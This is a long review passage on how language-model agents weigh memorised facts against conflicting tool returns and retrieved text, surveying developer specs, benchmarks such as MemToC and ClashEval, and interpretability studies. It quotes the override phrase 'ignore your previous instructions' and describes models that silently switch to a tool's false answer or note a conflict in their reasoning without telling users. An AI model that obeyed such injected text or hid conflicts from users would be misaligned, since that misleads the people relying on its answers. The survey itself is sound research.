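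Faithful uncertainty doesn't help with facts that have changed, however. A model that confidently names a former mayor as the current one may be reporting its confidence faithfully, but it is still wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can fix them. An agent that searches only when it is unsure would never look for the new name, but one that follows a crude rule such as "always look up who holds an office" would find it. Yona and colleagues treat such rules as a poor substitute for metacognition, but for changeable facts an agent needs both.

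The same difficulty affects their proposal for testing agents. They would penalise an agent for searching for a fact it already knows, or for trusting a source that conflicts with known knowledge, even if its final answer is right. That makes sense if "known" means the model has a correct answer. If testers counted everything the model states confidently as known, they would penalise an agent for believing a source that names the new mayor.

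Training a model in metacognition has its own problems. A training example with the answer "I don't know" can be right for one model but not another, and it can become wrong for the same model as training goes on. If the model does know the fact, the example teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have. A model might also learn to hedge whenever it sees a rare name, which could be mistaken for self-awareness. Yona and colleagues also cite growing evidence that post-training makes models more overconfident, which would remove some of the signal they want to use.

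Yona and colleagues also consider the objection that models may already represent internally which of their statements are true, and that researchers only need better ways to read this off. If so, AUROC could rise well above 0.85 and most of the trade-off would disappear. They doubt that such a representation exists for the whole range of obscure facts, but think it is worth looking for. Their paper makes an argument and does not run experiments on agents. Its claim that current agents lack this self-awareness relies on other researchers' findings of tool overuse, which means calling a tool for a question the model would have answered correctly without it.

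### The "cognitive core"

Giving models less memory might reduce conflicts between memory and tools. In a social media post in June 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for capability. It would run permanently on a personal computer, make heavy use of tools and consult larger models online when necessary. In his example, the model hasn't memorised when William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it vaguely recognises the name and can look the date up. In an interview that October, he added that knowledge may be holding current models back because they rely on it too much.

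Karpathy's proposal makes *m* small, which leaves few questions on which only memory is right, so deferring to tools loses almost no correct answers. A model with this design would also have less need to assess the reliability of its own memory. It could treat any specific date it recalls as unreliable, whereas a large model has to work out which of its millions of dates are correct.

But a model with no relevant memory can't notice when its tool is wrong. If *t* is 0.9, it passes on a wrong answer one time in ten. The words "vaguely recognises" are therefore important in Karpathy's example. Someone who has heard of William the Conqueror will notice that a page about a modern racehorse of that name is the wrong page. A useful core would still have to know roughly what each name refers to and what answers are plausible, which is a good deal of knowledge. It would also have to look up nearly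 every fact, and without a connection it would have only the files on the computer.

Yona and colleagues, like Karpathy, want a model that recognises what it doesn't know, but they disagree with him about the value of stored facts. They want developers to keep adding knowledge, and write that a more knowledgeable model with good metacognition is strictly better than one with only one of these strengths. Karpathy sees some of that knowledge as a burden. Which view is right depends on how cleanly reasoning can be separated from facts. The limited memory models of Zhao and colleagues mildly support Karpathy's view, since they stored fewer facts but did about as well as ordinary models on general tests of language understanding. But those models were small, and the tests didn't require the kind of problem-solving he has in mind.

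### What developers tell their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents rank instructions in a fixed order. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks them by source. The Spec's own basic rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, developers, users and finally tool messages, which have "no authority". If a web page contains the sentence "ignore your previous instructions", the model should not obey it.

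This ranking is about authority over the model's actions, which is different from credibility about facts. An agent needn't follow instructions in a property record, but the record is still the best evidence of when the house was built. The model's own earlier messages are at the same level of the hierarchy, so the ranking doesn't favour memory over tools. OpenAI usually lets the model decide which tools to use, if any.

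OpenAI has changed its Model Spec twice since August 2026 in ways relevant to factual answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the 29 October version organises the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about.

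The October version also has a new section, "Consider context carefully", on earlier conversations, saved notes about the user, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes its main rule, that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh how useful the material is against the risk that it is outdated or unsuitable for the audience, or that the model has misunderstood it.

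An agent that pays a user's invoices automatically faces something like a knowledge conflict when an invoice arrives with changed bank details. If it followed a rule of trusting the newest and most specific source, it would accept the new details, but the invoice may be fraudulent and the payment could be hard to recover. The agent should ask the user before paying, since a question is a small inconvenience by comparison. If only the supplier's telephone number had changed, interrupting the user would hardly be worthwhile.

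But the section is mainly about people's intentions and preferences, and gives less help with disputed facts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writes that many of the new version's examples have answers that several considerations already settle, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Few readers would want an agent to send money to a stranger's bank account without asking, but it is harder to say what the agent should do when two respectable websites give different construction years and the model remembers a third.

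The first version of OpenAI's Spec, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Placing a hedged wrong answer below no answer partly conflicts with the position of Yona and colleagues, who regard a hedged error as a useful hypothesis. The ranking also doesn't specify how much better or worse each outcome is, so a model cannot use it alone to decide whether to offer an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct.

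Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, but the two companies say similar things about tool results. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool returns as information rather than commands, and to use good judgment about the content. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be more sceptical of unreliable websites. How much Claude should defer therefore depends on the tool, as the arithmetic suggests. Anthropic also asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

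More specific rules appear in the system prompts that Anthropic publishes, which are the instructions placed at the start of conversations in its Claude apps. Several of the 2025 prompts gave the model its knowledge cutoff and the current date. They told a model without a search tool to answer questions about current news or officeholders with its most recent information and to say that things might have changed. They also told it not to confirm or deny claims about events after the cutoff, because it could not verify them. These rules apply to types of question, and they cover the case of the new mayor. The prompts even stated who had won the 2024 US presidential election, which put that fact in the model's context so that it did not have to rely on memory or a search.

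Neither company tells its models always to believe a tool over memory, or the reverse. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't explicitly cover, and most factual conflicts are of this kind. That judgment has to come from training, and a written rule doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and the October 2026 version repeats the warning. In March 2026 the company published a set of tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* as a way to measure how well models follow the Spec. Testing judgment about conflicting sources is harder than testing whether a model follows a fixed ranking of sources, because the tester has to know which source was right and whether the model could have known.

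## Controlled experiments in which memory and tool disagree

Researchers usually create a disagreement between sources to test how a model handles it. They ask the model a question closed-book and record its answer. Then they ask again with a source in the context that gives a different answer, and record which of the two answers the model repeats. They know which answer is right because they wrote the false source themselves or altered a true one.

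Results from this design have varied widely since 2021. Some models have seemed to keep their memorized answers, while others have seemed to adopt almost any answer the source gave. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers made the false source.

### From swapped names to graded errors

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made false sources by replacing one name with another. They changed "The United States declared war on Germany" to "declared war on Taiwan" in a passage about the First World War. When they asked a model whom the US had fought, it still answered Germany.

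The models were versions of T5, an early Google language model, which the researchers had trained to answer questions from passages. They tested only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unedited passage. Their measure, the memorization ratio, is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ how often it gives the substitute. Models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time. For models trained on questions about news stories, the figure reached 75%. Many of the remaining answers matched neither source.

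On questions like those in training, the ratio rose from under 15% in a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. It was also higher in models trained with less relevant passages, which makes sense because those models had often needed to answer without the text's help. Training on swapped passages brought the ratio close to zero.

However, after a name is swapped, the rest of the passage can still point to the old answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage that says London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", which is a reasonable response to such a muddled text.

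Xie and colleagues therefore generated their false sources from scratch:

1. They asked the model for a closed-book answer and a short passage of background supporting it.
2. They picked a different answer of the same type and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage in its favour.
3. A second model checked that each passage supported its answer.
4. They dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own background passage, since it evidently had no firm answer to begin with.

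The models then chose between the remembered answer, the new answer and "uncertain". Although they were supposedly resistant to contrary evidence, they almost always abandoned the remembered answer when they read only two false passages. GPT-4's memorization ratio was 8.9%, and ChatGPT's was 3.7%.

But when Xie and colleagues showed GPT-4 one passage for each answer, the ratio rose to 65%, and to about 80% for the best-known subjects. Even when two passages contradicted its memory and only one supported it, GPT-4 chose the remembered answer about half the time. Search engines often return pages that disagree, so memory may affect answers more with a search engine than with a tool that returns a single value. The order of the passages also affected some models. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, had a ratio of 33% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 83% when it came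 second.

These two studies measured which source a model preferred, not how often it picked the right one. A model that always ignored false documents would also ignore true ones. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested models with both true and false documents, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. They varied the size of the error by multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and by changing a name like Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

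When only the document was right, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each followed it 90% of the time. When only memory was right, GPT-4o followed the false document 61% of the time and Claude 31%. So Claude followed false documents less often than GPT-4o without following correct ones less often.

All the models were less likely to adopt the document's answer when it was further from the truth. They were also less likely to adopt it when they had assigned their own answer a high probability. For every ten percentage points of added probability, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

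Wu and colleagues used this relationship to build a simple correction, which measures the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, ranks each score against others of the same kind, and keeps the answer with the higher rank. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, so the model's probabilities contained information that its ordinary answers did not fully reflect. However, the dataset has far more false documents than a normal search would return. The correction also made GPT-4o reject true documents more often, so with a source that is right nine times in ten, it could introduce more errors than it fixes.

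### Conflicts that arise without planting

A tool's answer can also conflict with the model's memory because the model used the tool badly. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, looked for naturally occurring conflicts by asking each question twice, first telling the model to use only its memory and then only its tools. They discarded responses that broke these instructions and counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed.

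The questions came from school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects. The table shows conflicts as a percentage of all questions, grouped by which answer was right.

| Model | Conflicts | Only tool right | Only memory right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
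| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| Watt 8B | 48.6 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 24.9 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 44.0 |

When the tool and memory disagreed, the tool was right more often for the first three models, while memory was right more often for the other four, by a huge margin for the last two. Calculators rarely get sums wrong, so those four models were probably choosing the wrong tool, passing it the wrong input or misreading the output. Always trusting the tool would have made their answers worse.

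Conflicts were most common in mathematics and other technical subjects, less common in questions about obscure facts, and least common in the humanities and social sciences. In arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, the answers from memory and from the tool often differed more than 70% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then showed each model both of its answers and asked it to resolve the conflict. The larger models had no strong preference. GPT-4o, for example, scored 41.7% for wrongly favouring tools and 41.9% for wrongly favouring memory. The three weakest models almost never wrongly favoured the tool. These scores are hard to interpret precisely because the paper defines them as error rates within conflicts but discusses them as shares of all answers.

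None of the tested remedies worked well. A warning about misinformation reduced conflicts by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. Rephrasing an answer as somebody's opinion made conflicts slightly more common for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Retrieving extra documents helped most, reducing conflicts by 2 to 20 points, but Groq-Llama-3 still had conflicts on 74% of questions. A lower conflict rate does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because memory and tool can give the same wrong answer.

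### MemToC and its four cases

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, August 2026) combined the two approaches. It used tool returns, as Cheng and colleagues did, but controlled whether each return was correct.

They began with ToolHop, a collection of multi-step questions with working tool calls, and extracted the steps that ask for a single fact. After removing duplicates, ambiguous wording and doubtful answers, they had 542 questions. For each one, they prepared a plausible wrong answer for the tool to return. One question asks which actor played Colonel Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. The right answer is Harry Morgan, but the false tool result names McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer in the series. In the paper's sample episode, the model answered Morgan from memory and Stevenson after reading the tool result.

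Each of the 542 questions appears in four versions, in which the tool returns a correct result, a wrong result, an error message or nothing. With three wordings of the instructions, that makes 542 × 4 × 3 = 6,504 episodes. The prompt presents the tool call as already made, so the benchmark tests only what a model does after the call. The prompt also includes an instruction to use the output "together with your judgment".

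An invented example shows how the scoring works. Suppose two models are asked what year the Marlow Street Bridge opened, and the right answer is 1931. Closed-book, one model answers 1931 and the other answers 1928. The tool falsely returns 1934.

| Closed-book answer | Tool return | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 (right) | 1931 (right) | Answer 1931 |
| 1931 (right) | 1934 (wrong) | Keep 1931 |
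| 1928 (wrong) | 1931 (right) | Switch to 1931 |
| 1928 (wrong) | 1934 (wrong) | Point out the disagreement and abstain |

Retention means keeping a correct answer in the second row. A model fails the second row if it always trusts the tool, and the third if it always trusts memory.

The model's input does not show which row applies. In each of the last three rows, the year in the model's memory differs from the year it reads, so even a model with good judgment would sometimes pick a year in the last row, where the benchmark counts abstaining as correct.

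Varlamov and colleagues tested five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the four that were trained to follow instructions. The last column shows results for the control, in which the tool returns an error.

| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong tool | Followed a right tool when memory was wrong | Repeated a wrong return when both were wrong | Abstained after a tool error |
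|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% | 80.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 73.9% |

The models followed the tool in most cases, whether it was right or wrong. That may still be sensible when their memory is this weak, since Llama's closed-book guesses on one wording were right for only 162 of 540 questions. The problem is that the models deferred nearly as readily when their memory was good.

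The error control shows that these models can abstain. Gemma abstained after almost every error message, yet it gave up a right answer more than 90% of the time when the tool returned a plausible name or date. How often a model abstains and how often it falls back on its memory both depend on the type of error. Qwen abstained after 89% of "service unavailable" messages but 43% of timeouts. On questions that Llama had answered correctly closed-book, it went back to its own answer 9% of the time when the service was unavailable and 35% of the time when the tool refused permission.

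The models also changed their answers without saying so. Two annotators read 120 responses to wrong tool returns and found none that mentioned a conflict between the return and what the model knew. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A user who reads only "McLean Stevenson" can't tell that the model's earlier answer was a different name. In a separate exercise with 100 conflicts, annotators generally preferred responses that disclosed the disagreement.

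### Wording, presentation and size

Rewording the instructions changed each model's retention by 7 to 15 percentage points, often more than the gap between models. Qwen had the highest retention of the four under one wording and the lowest under another. So although the benchmark is good evidence that these models defer heavily, it is a poor way to tell which defers most.

The standard prompt includes a sentence telling the model that it can't call the tool again and should answer now. Although this sentence has no bearing on reliability, removing it made Llama follow correct returns 9 points less often, while its retention hardly changed.

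Varlamov and colleagues also presented the same value to models as a snippet from a document search instead of a tool return. When the value was wrong, Llama repeated it 11 points less often from the snippet than from the tool, and Qwen 35 points less often. The other three models showed no clear difference. Llama became just as reluctant to accept a correct snippet, so it was trusting snippets less overall rather than getting better at spotting wrong ones. Experiments with documents may therefore understate how much some models defer to tools.

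The size of the error mattered less than in *ClashEval*. When Varlamov and colleagues replaced the false values with more distant ones, such as a person from another century, the four instruction-trained models kept their right answers no more often. But when both sources were wrong, the models repeated the distant values less often than the closer ones, so implausibility had some effect.

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was only a little better. It kept 21% of its correct answers when the tool was wrong and followed a correct tool 96% of the time. When its memory and the tool were both wrong, it repeated the tool's answer in 85% of cases. It abstained after only 44% of tool errors, less often than any of the smaller models. This was a single run with a compressed version of a newer model, so it can't isolate the effect of size.

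Other evidence suggests that more capable agents can defer more to their tools. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked agents to sort academic papers by topic with the help of a graph neural network, a program that classifies items using the links between them. Agents built on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the tool 60% of the time, and agents built on the 7-billion version agreed 98% of the time. A more capable agent might agree more often because the tool is usually right, but an agent that agrees 98% of the time can correct the tool in at most 2% of cases.

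### Prompts and training that try to improve the choice

Varlamov and colleagues tried three added instructions. The first was a warning that tools may be wrong or out of date, and the second was to trust the model's own knowledge when confident. Averaged over the three wordings, the first raised Llama's retention by 13 points and the second by 32. Llama also followed correct returns less often (by 7 and 9 points, respectively) and abstained less often after tool errors (by 61 and 54 points). The third instruction was to report any conflict and to answer "UNKNOWN" if the model couldn't tell which side was right. Under the standard wording, it cut Llama's use of correct returns from 88% to 24%.

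They then tried two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce a desired answer, and direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to favour a desired answer over a rejected one. Half of the training examples had a correct return, which the model should follow, and half had a wrong one, which it should override. The researchers tested each model on questions whose facts had not appeared in its training. They counted a method as successful only if retention rose without a detectable fall in the use of correct returns.

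| Model | SFT: retention | SFT: following a right tool | DPO: retention | DPO: following a right tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.3 | no clear change | +5.8 | no clear change |
| Gemma 2 9B | +17.0 | +5.6 | +9.3 | no clear change |
| Qwen2.5 7B | no improvement | +5.9 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Mistral 7B | +41.8 | −27.6 | +6.0 | −4.5 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. Both methods succeeded on Llama and Gemma and failed on Mistral and Qwen. Mistral's large gain under SFT came from relying less on tools in general, and its abstention rate after tool errors fell by 58 points. Qwen became more likely to repeat whatever the tool returned, right or wrong. Only Gemma with SFT passed under each of the three wordings separately.

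As a side effect, 19 of the 20 combinations of model and method, counting both prompts and training, made the model abstain less often after tool errors or on unanswerable questions. Teaching a model to override a tool seems to make it more willing to answer in general, which is a bad tradeoff if the tool returns errors more often than wrong answers.

The improvements carried over only partly to other material. On multiple-choice science questions, DPO training raised Gemma's retention from 67% to 78% when the false answer came as a bare tool value, but only from 31% to 36% when it came in a passage. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 28% to 21%.

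Varlamov and colleagues also looked for the remembered answer inside the models just before they responded. They used a lens, a method that converts a model's internal activity into a ranking of possible next words. In Llama, the correct answer typically ranked first even when the model went on to repeat the tool's false result, and in Gemma it ranked second. Both models therefore still had the correct answer available when they wrote the false one. In Qwen, the remembered answer ranked around 26,000th, no better than an unrelated one.

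In an earlier version of the benchmark, they tried to change which answer the models chose by directly adjusting their internal activity. They could make Gemma and Llama stop giving the tool's answer, but the models then usually gave a third answer instead of the remembered one. Strong adjustments sometimes led Gemma to write its own answer and attribute it to the tool.

### Returns that are irrelevant or incomplete

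A search can return text that neither contradicts memory nor answers the question. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT questions it had previously answered from memory, each with one irrelevant passage that gave no reason to doubt the original answer. ChatGPT chose the remembered answer only 10% of the time, gave an answer drawn from the irrelevant passage 18% of the time and chose "uncertain" for the rest. Llama 2 7B took its answer from the irrelevant passage 92% of the time.

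Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated cases where the retrieved text is enough to answer a question from those where it is not. They call context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. If the question is what country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because he might live in Paris, Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency with 93% accuracy on 115 human-labelled examples, so the researchers used it to sort three larger question sets.

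Adding retrieved text made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without it and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's only from 34% to 31%. Part of this fall is desirable, since the text often contained the answer. But when it didn't, the models frequently gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Claude abstained more than the others in these cases and also got fewer questions right.

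Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would discard many correct answers. The leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, mostly because they already knew the answer, though sometimes they made a lucky guess or the partial text filled a gap in their knowledge. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a small separate program to decide when to withhold an answer, using both the sufficiency of the text and the model's own confidence. This increased the share of the system's answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. Fine-tuning the models to say "I don't know" was less reliable, and the tuned models still gave false answers more often than they abstained.

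### Planted errors and forced guesses

A planted error usually replaces a single value with another of the same type. Errors in real tools also come from stale records, mismatched names and broken queries, and may include clues such as an old date or the wrong address. An agent could learn to spot those clues without getting better at resisting a planted name. It could also do well on planted errors but miss real ones, such as a stale price that was once correct and looks normal.

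Small choices in how false values are planted can also change the result. While developing MemToC, Varlamov and colleagues replaced almost all the false values in an early version with more plausible ones, and the rate at which models repeated a false return rose by 15 to 22 points. The retention figure for the 70B model fell from 84% in an earlier version of the benchmark to 21% in the final one. So none of these rates can serve as an estimate of how often a deployed agent will repeat a tool's mistake, which also depends on how often the tool is wrong.

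A closed-book answer is also an imperfect measure of a model's beliefs. MemToC requires a best guess, but when the researchers allowed Qwen to answer "UNKNOWN" instead, it did so on 104 of 107 trial questions. Varlamov and colleagues treat their retention rates as upper bounds on how well models keep correct answers in ordinary use. But with forced guessing, the test also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Abandoning a lucky guess is reasonable when a tool returns a different answer, so low retention reflects justified doubt as well as poor judgment.

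MemToC also skips the step in which an agent decides to call a tool and writes the request. When Llama wrote its own calls freely, its answers matched the tool's value in 33% of episodes, compared with 99% when software forced the calls into the right format. Without that constraint, Llama sent arguments of the wrong type, such as the text "true" instead of a true-or-false value. Because the prompt forbids a second call, the benchmark can't test whether an agent that notices a conflict would check another source, which is often the best thing to do.

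### Tests of frontier models

*MemToC* includes no commercial models, but two other studies from 2026 gave such models false text in the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions about facts such as a film's director. When a single false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had already given its own answer and then read that a new source disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

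The models followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known. Once it had committed to an answer, Llama 4 Maverick still switched to the false one on 85% of questions about obscure subjects and 54% of those about famous ones. The instructions mattered even more. All five models followed the false sentence nearly every time when told to answer only from the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. A rate of 99% therefore doesn't mean that Claude believed the sentence. When a statement is followed by a question about it, the model may treat the task as reading comprehension.

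Jeripity Venkata argues that this explains why earlier studies seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues used passages with obvious inconsistencies, while Xie and colleagues used fluent ones. Models also behave differently when the context already contains their own answer, as it did when Xie and colleagues supplied passages supporting both sides.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, checked more carefully what the models knew. They used 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then gave the models an encyclopedia-style article arguing for a wrong answer. They also ran the same test on two older collections of false passages.

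Taken together, the models gave the false answer in most cases on every collection except FaithEval, whose claims are openly absurd. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. The models knew these facts reliably, so lucky guesses can't explain much of this deference. The sources were documents, though, and MemToC's comparison of formats suggests that some models might have deferred even more if a tool had returned the same values.

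About a third of the responses pointed out the conflict, compared with none of the 120 in MemToC. The models were newer, and Luo and colleagues had asked for a justification of two to four sentences, which gave the models a chance to mention it. Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and the two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their replies, so they sometimes noted the conflict without telling the user.

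Luo and colleagues then embedded the false documents in realistic requests, from updating a personal blog to drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 more often did the work, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Neither model became consistently more careful when the stakes, the subject and the document's apparent authority called for it.

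## Studies of model internals: how memory and context compete

Behavioural experiments record which answer a model gives, but not what happened inside it. In two of the four model families that Varlamov and colleagues probed, the correct answer still ranked near the top internally even as the model repeated a tool's false one. Those models still held the fact, so some other part of the computation must have favoured the text in the context. Other researchers have tried to identify that part and test whether changing it changes the answer.

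### Reading, removing and pushing

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds to these numbers. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's activations after the final layer. Attention heads, which are small components within a layer, copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The layer's feed-forward block then processes each token separately, and seems to hold much of what the model has memorised. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as basketball or a famous name.

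Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers switch off a component or push the activations in a chosen direction (known as steering) and see whether the answer changes. Either intervention can also damage the model, so researchers need other measurements to interpret a changed answer.

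### Familiar names and invented answers

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, answers or declines to answer questions about people. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model, and it replied that it could find no record of him. The features behind this reply appeared to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features that mark a well-known name suppressed these default features, and the model answered "basketball".

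They then raised the known-name features for Batkin, which made Claude name a sport more or less at random, occasionally chess. Lowering these features for Jordan sometimes made Claude sound unsure.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a landmark paper in his field that other people wrote. Known-name features were also active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. Asked about a less famous researcher, Claude declined to name a paper.

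This is one mechanism for misapplied knowledge. The paper exists and Karpathy works on deep learning, but the model wrongly connected them. The same could happen with the house in the second phase of a development. The model recognizes the development's name from articles about the first phase, so the name might suppress "I don't know", and 2012 would be the year the model recalls most easily. A completely unfamiliar name would be safer, because nothing would suppress the default answer of "I don't know".

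The researchers acknowledge that their account is incomplete. They had to push the features far beyond their normal range, and raising the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan.

Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), had already found similar features in Google's Gemma models, using questions about films, cities, players and songs. Raising the known-entity feature made a model more likely to invent facts about a made-up athlete, and steering could also make it refuse questions about entities it knew. The features came from a base model, yet they also controlled refusals in the chat version. So even if a base model guesses about unfamiliar entities, as Kalai and colleagues predict, it may already contain a signal that they are unfamiliar, and later training seems to have used that signal to produce refusals.

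### Memory heads and context heads

A familiar-name signal affects whether the model answers at all, but something else must determine whether it gives the answer from memory or a conflicting one from the context. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which were already old models at the time. They gave a model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked it for that country's capital. They used only countries whose capitals the model had named correctly without any added context.

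The researchers worked out a rough sequence by blocking the flow of information from one part of the prompt at a time. Information about what the question asks for reaches the last token first, followed by information about the country. In later layers, attention heads bring in candidate answers. Some, called "memory heads", mostly supply Paris, the answer the model learned in training, while others, called "context heads", mostly supply Rome, the answer given in the prompt.

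Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, switching off attention heads that worked against memory raised the use of the remembered capital from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off heads that worked against the context raised the use of the capital stated in the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Jin and colleagues did not test how this affected the models' other abilities.

They also tried prompts that stated both capitals. GPT-2 XL then gave the remembered capital 97.6% of the time, but it copied the answer from the prompt instead of recalling it. Similar copying may partly explain why GPT-4 kept its own answer much more often when Xie and colleagues showed it a passage for each side.

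Later work showed that heads do not divide neatly into two kinds. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2B the false capital first in a single sentence and then in a fluent paragraph. With the single sentence, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the likelihood of the false answer, by 11 to 18 percentage points each. With the paragraph, removing two of those four heads made the false answer less likely, by 13 and 17 points. A head's role therefore depends on what it receives from earlier layers.

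The effects of removing several heads are not additive. In the paragraph case, the correct answer initially had a probability of 0.03. This rose to 0.12 with an intervention on the best head and 0.24 with the best three, but only to 0.14 with the best ten.

Li, Chen and Tong offer a reason, worked out for a toy model with two layers. Training teaches it to recall facts and also to copy a word that followed the same cue earlier in the text, and one head can learn both jobs. In a conflict it gives the remembered answer if

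$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and the copied one otherwise. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are how strongly the head attends to the copied word and to the subject of the fact. $C_3$ and $C_4$ are how strongly it then promotes each answer. Removing the head removes both abilities.

The remedy is to run the model twice. The method first uses a few examples to identify heads that push the output in the same direction in every kind of prompt. The first run records these heads' outputs, and the second adds a scaled copy of them. Because the recording comes from an undisturbed run, changes to early heads can't distort what the later ones contribute. The table shows Gemma 2B's average accuracy across six kinds of fact when the aim was to answer from memory.

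| Method | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Removing heads, after Jin and colleagues | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Running twice | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Removing attention heads lowered the model's score by 17 points on questions with no conflict between memory and context. Jin and colleagues had warned of this kind of damage. Running the model twice avoided it but required more computation. But the method only pushes the model towards whichever source the operator has chosen. The context in these tests was deliberately false, so relying more on memory was always better.

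### A single direction

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the place in a model that sets its preference between memory and context. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a passage with a false claim, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to rely on it alone. After fine-tuning, the model could usually do both, as measured by pair accuracy, which requires the right response under both instructions.

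They then copied activations from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Changing the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer. The answers appeared in later layers, and layer 24 seemed important for both. So the model seems to encode which source to use before it retrieves the answer from that source.

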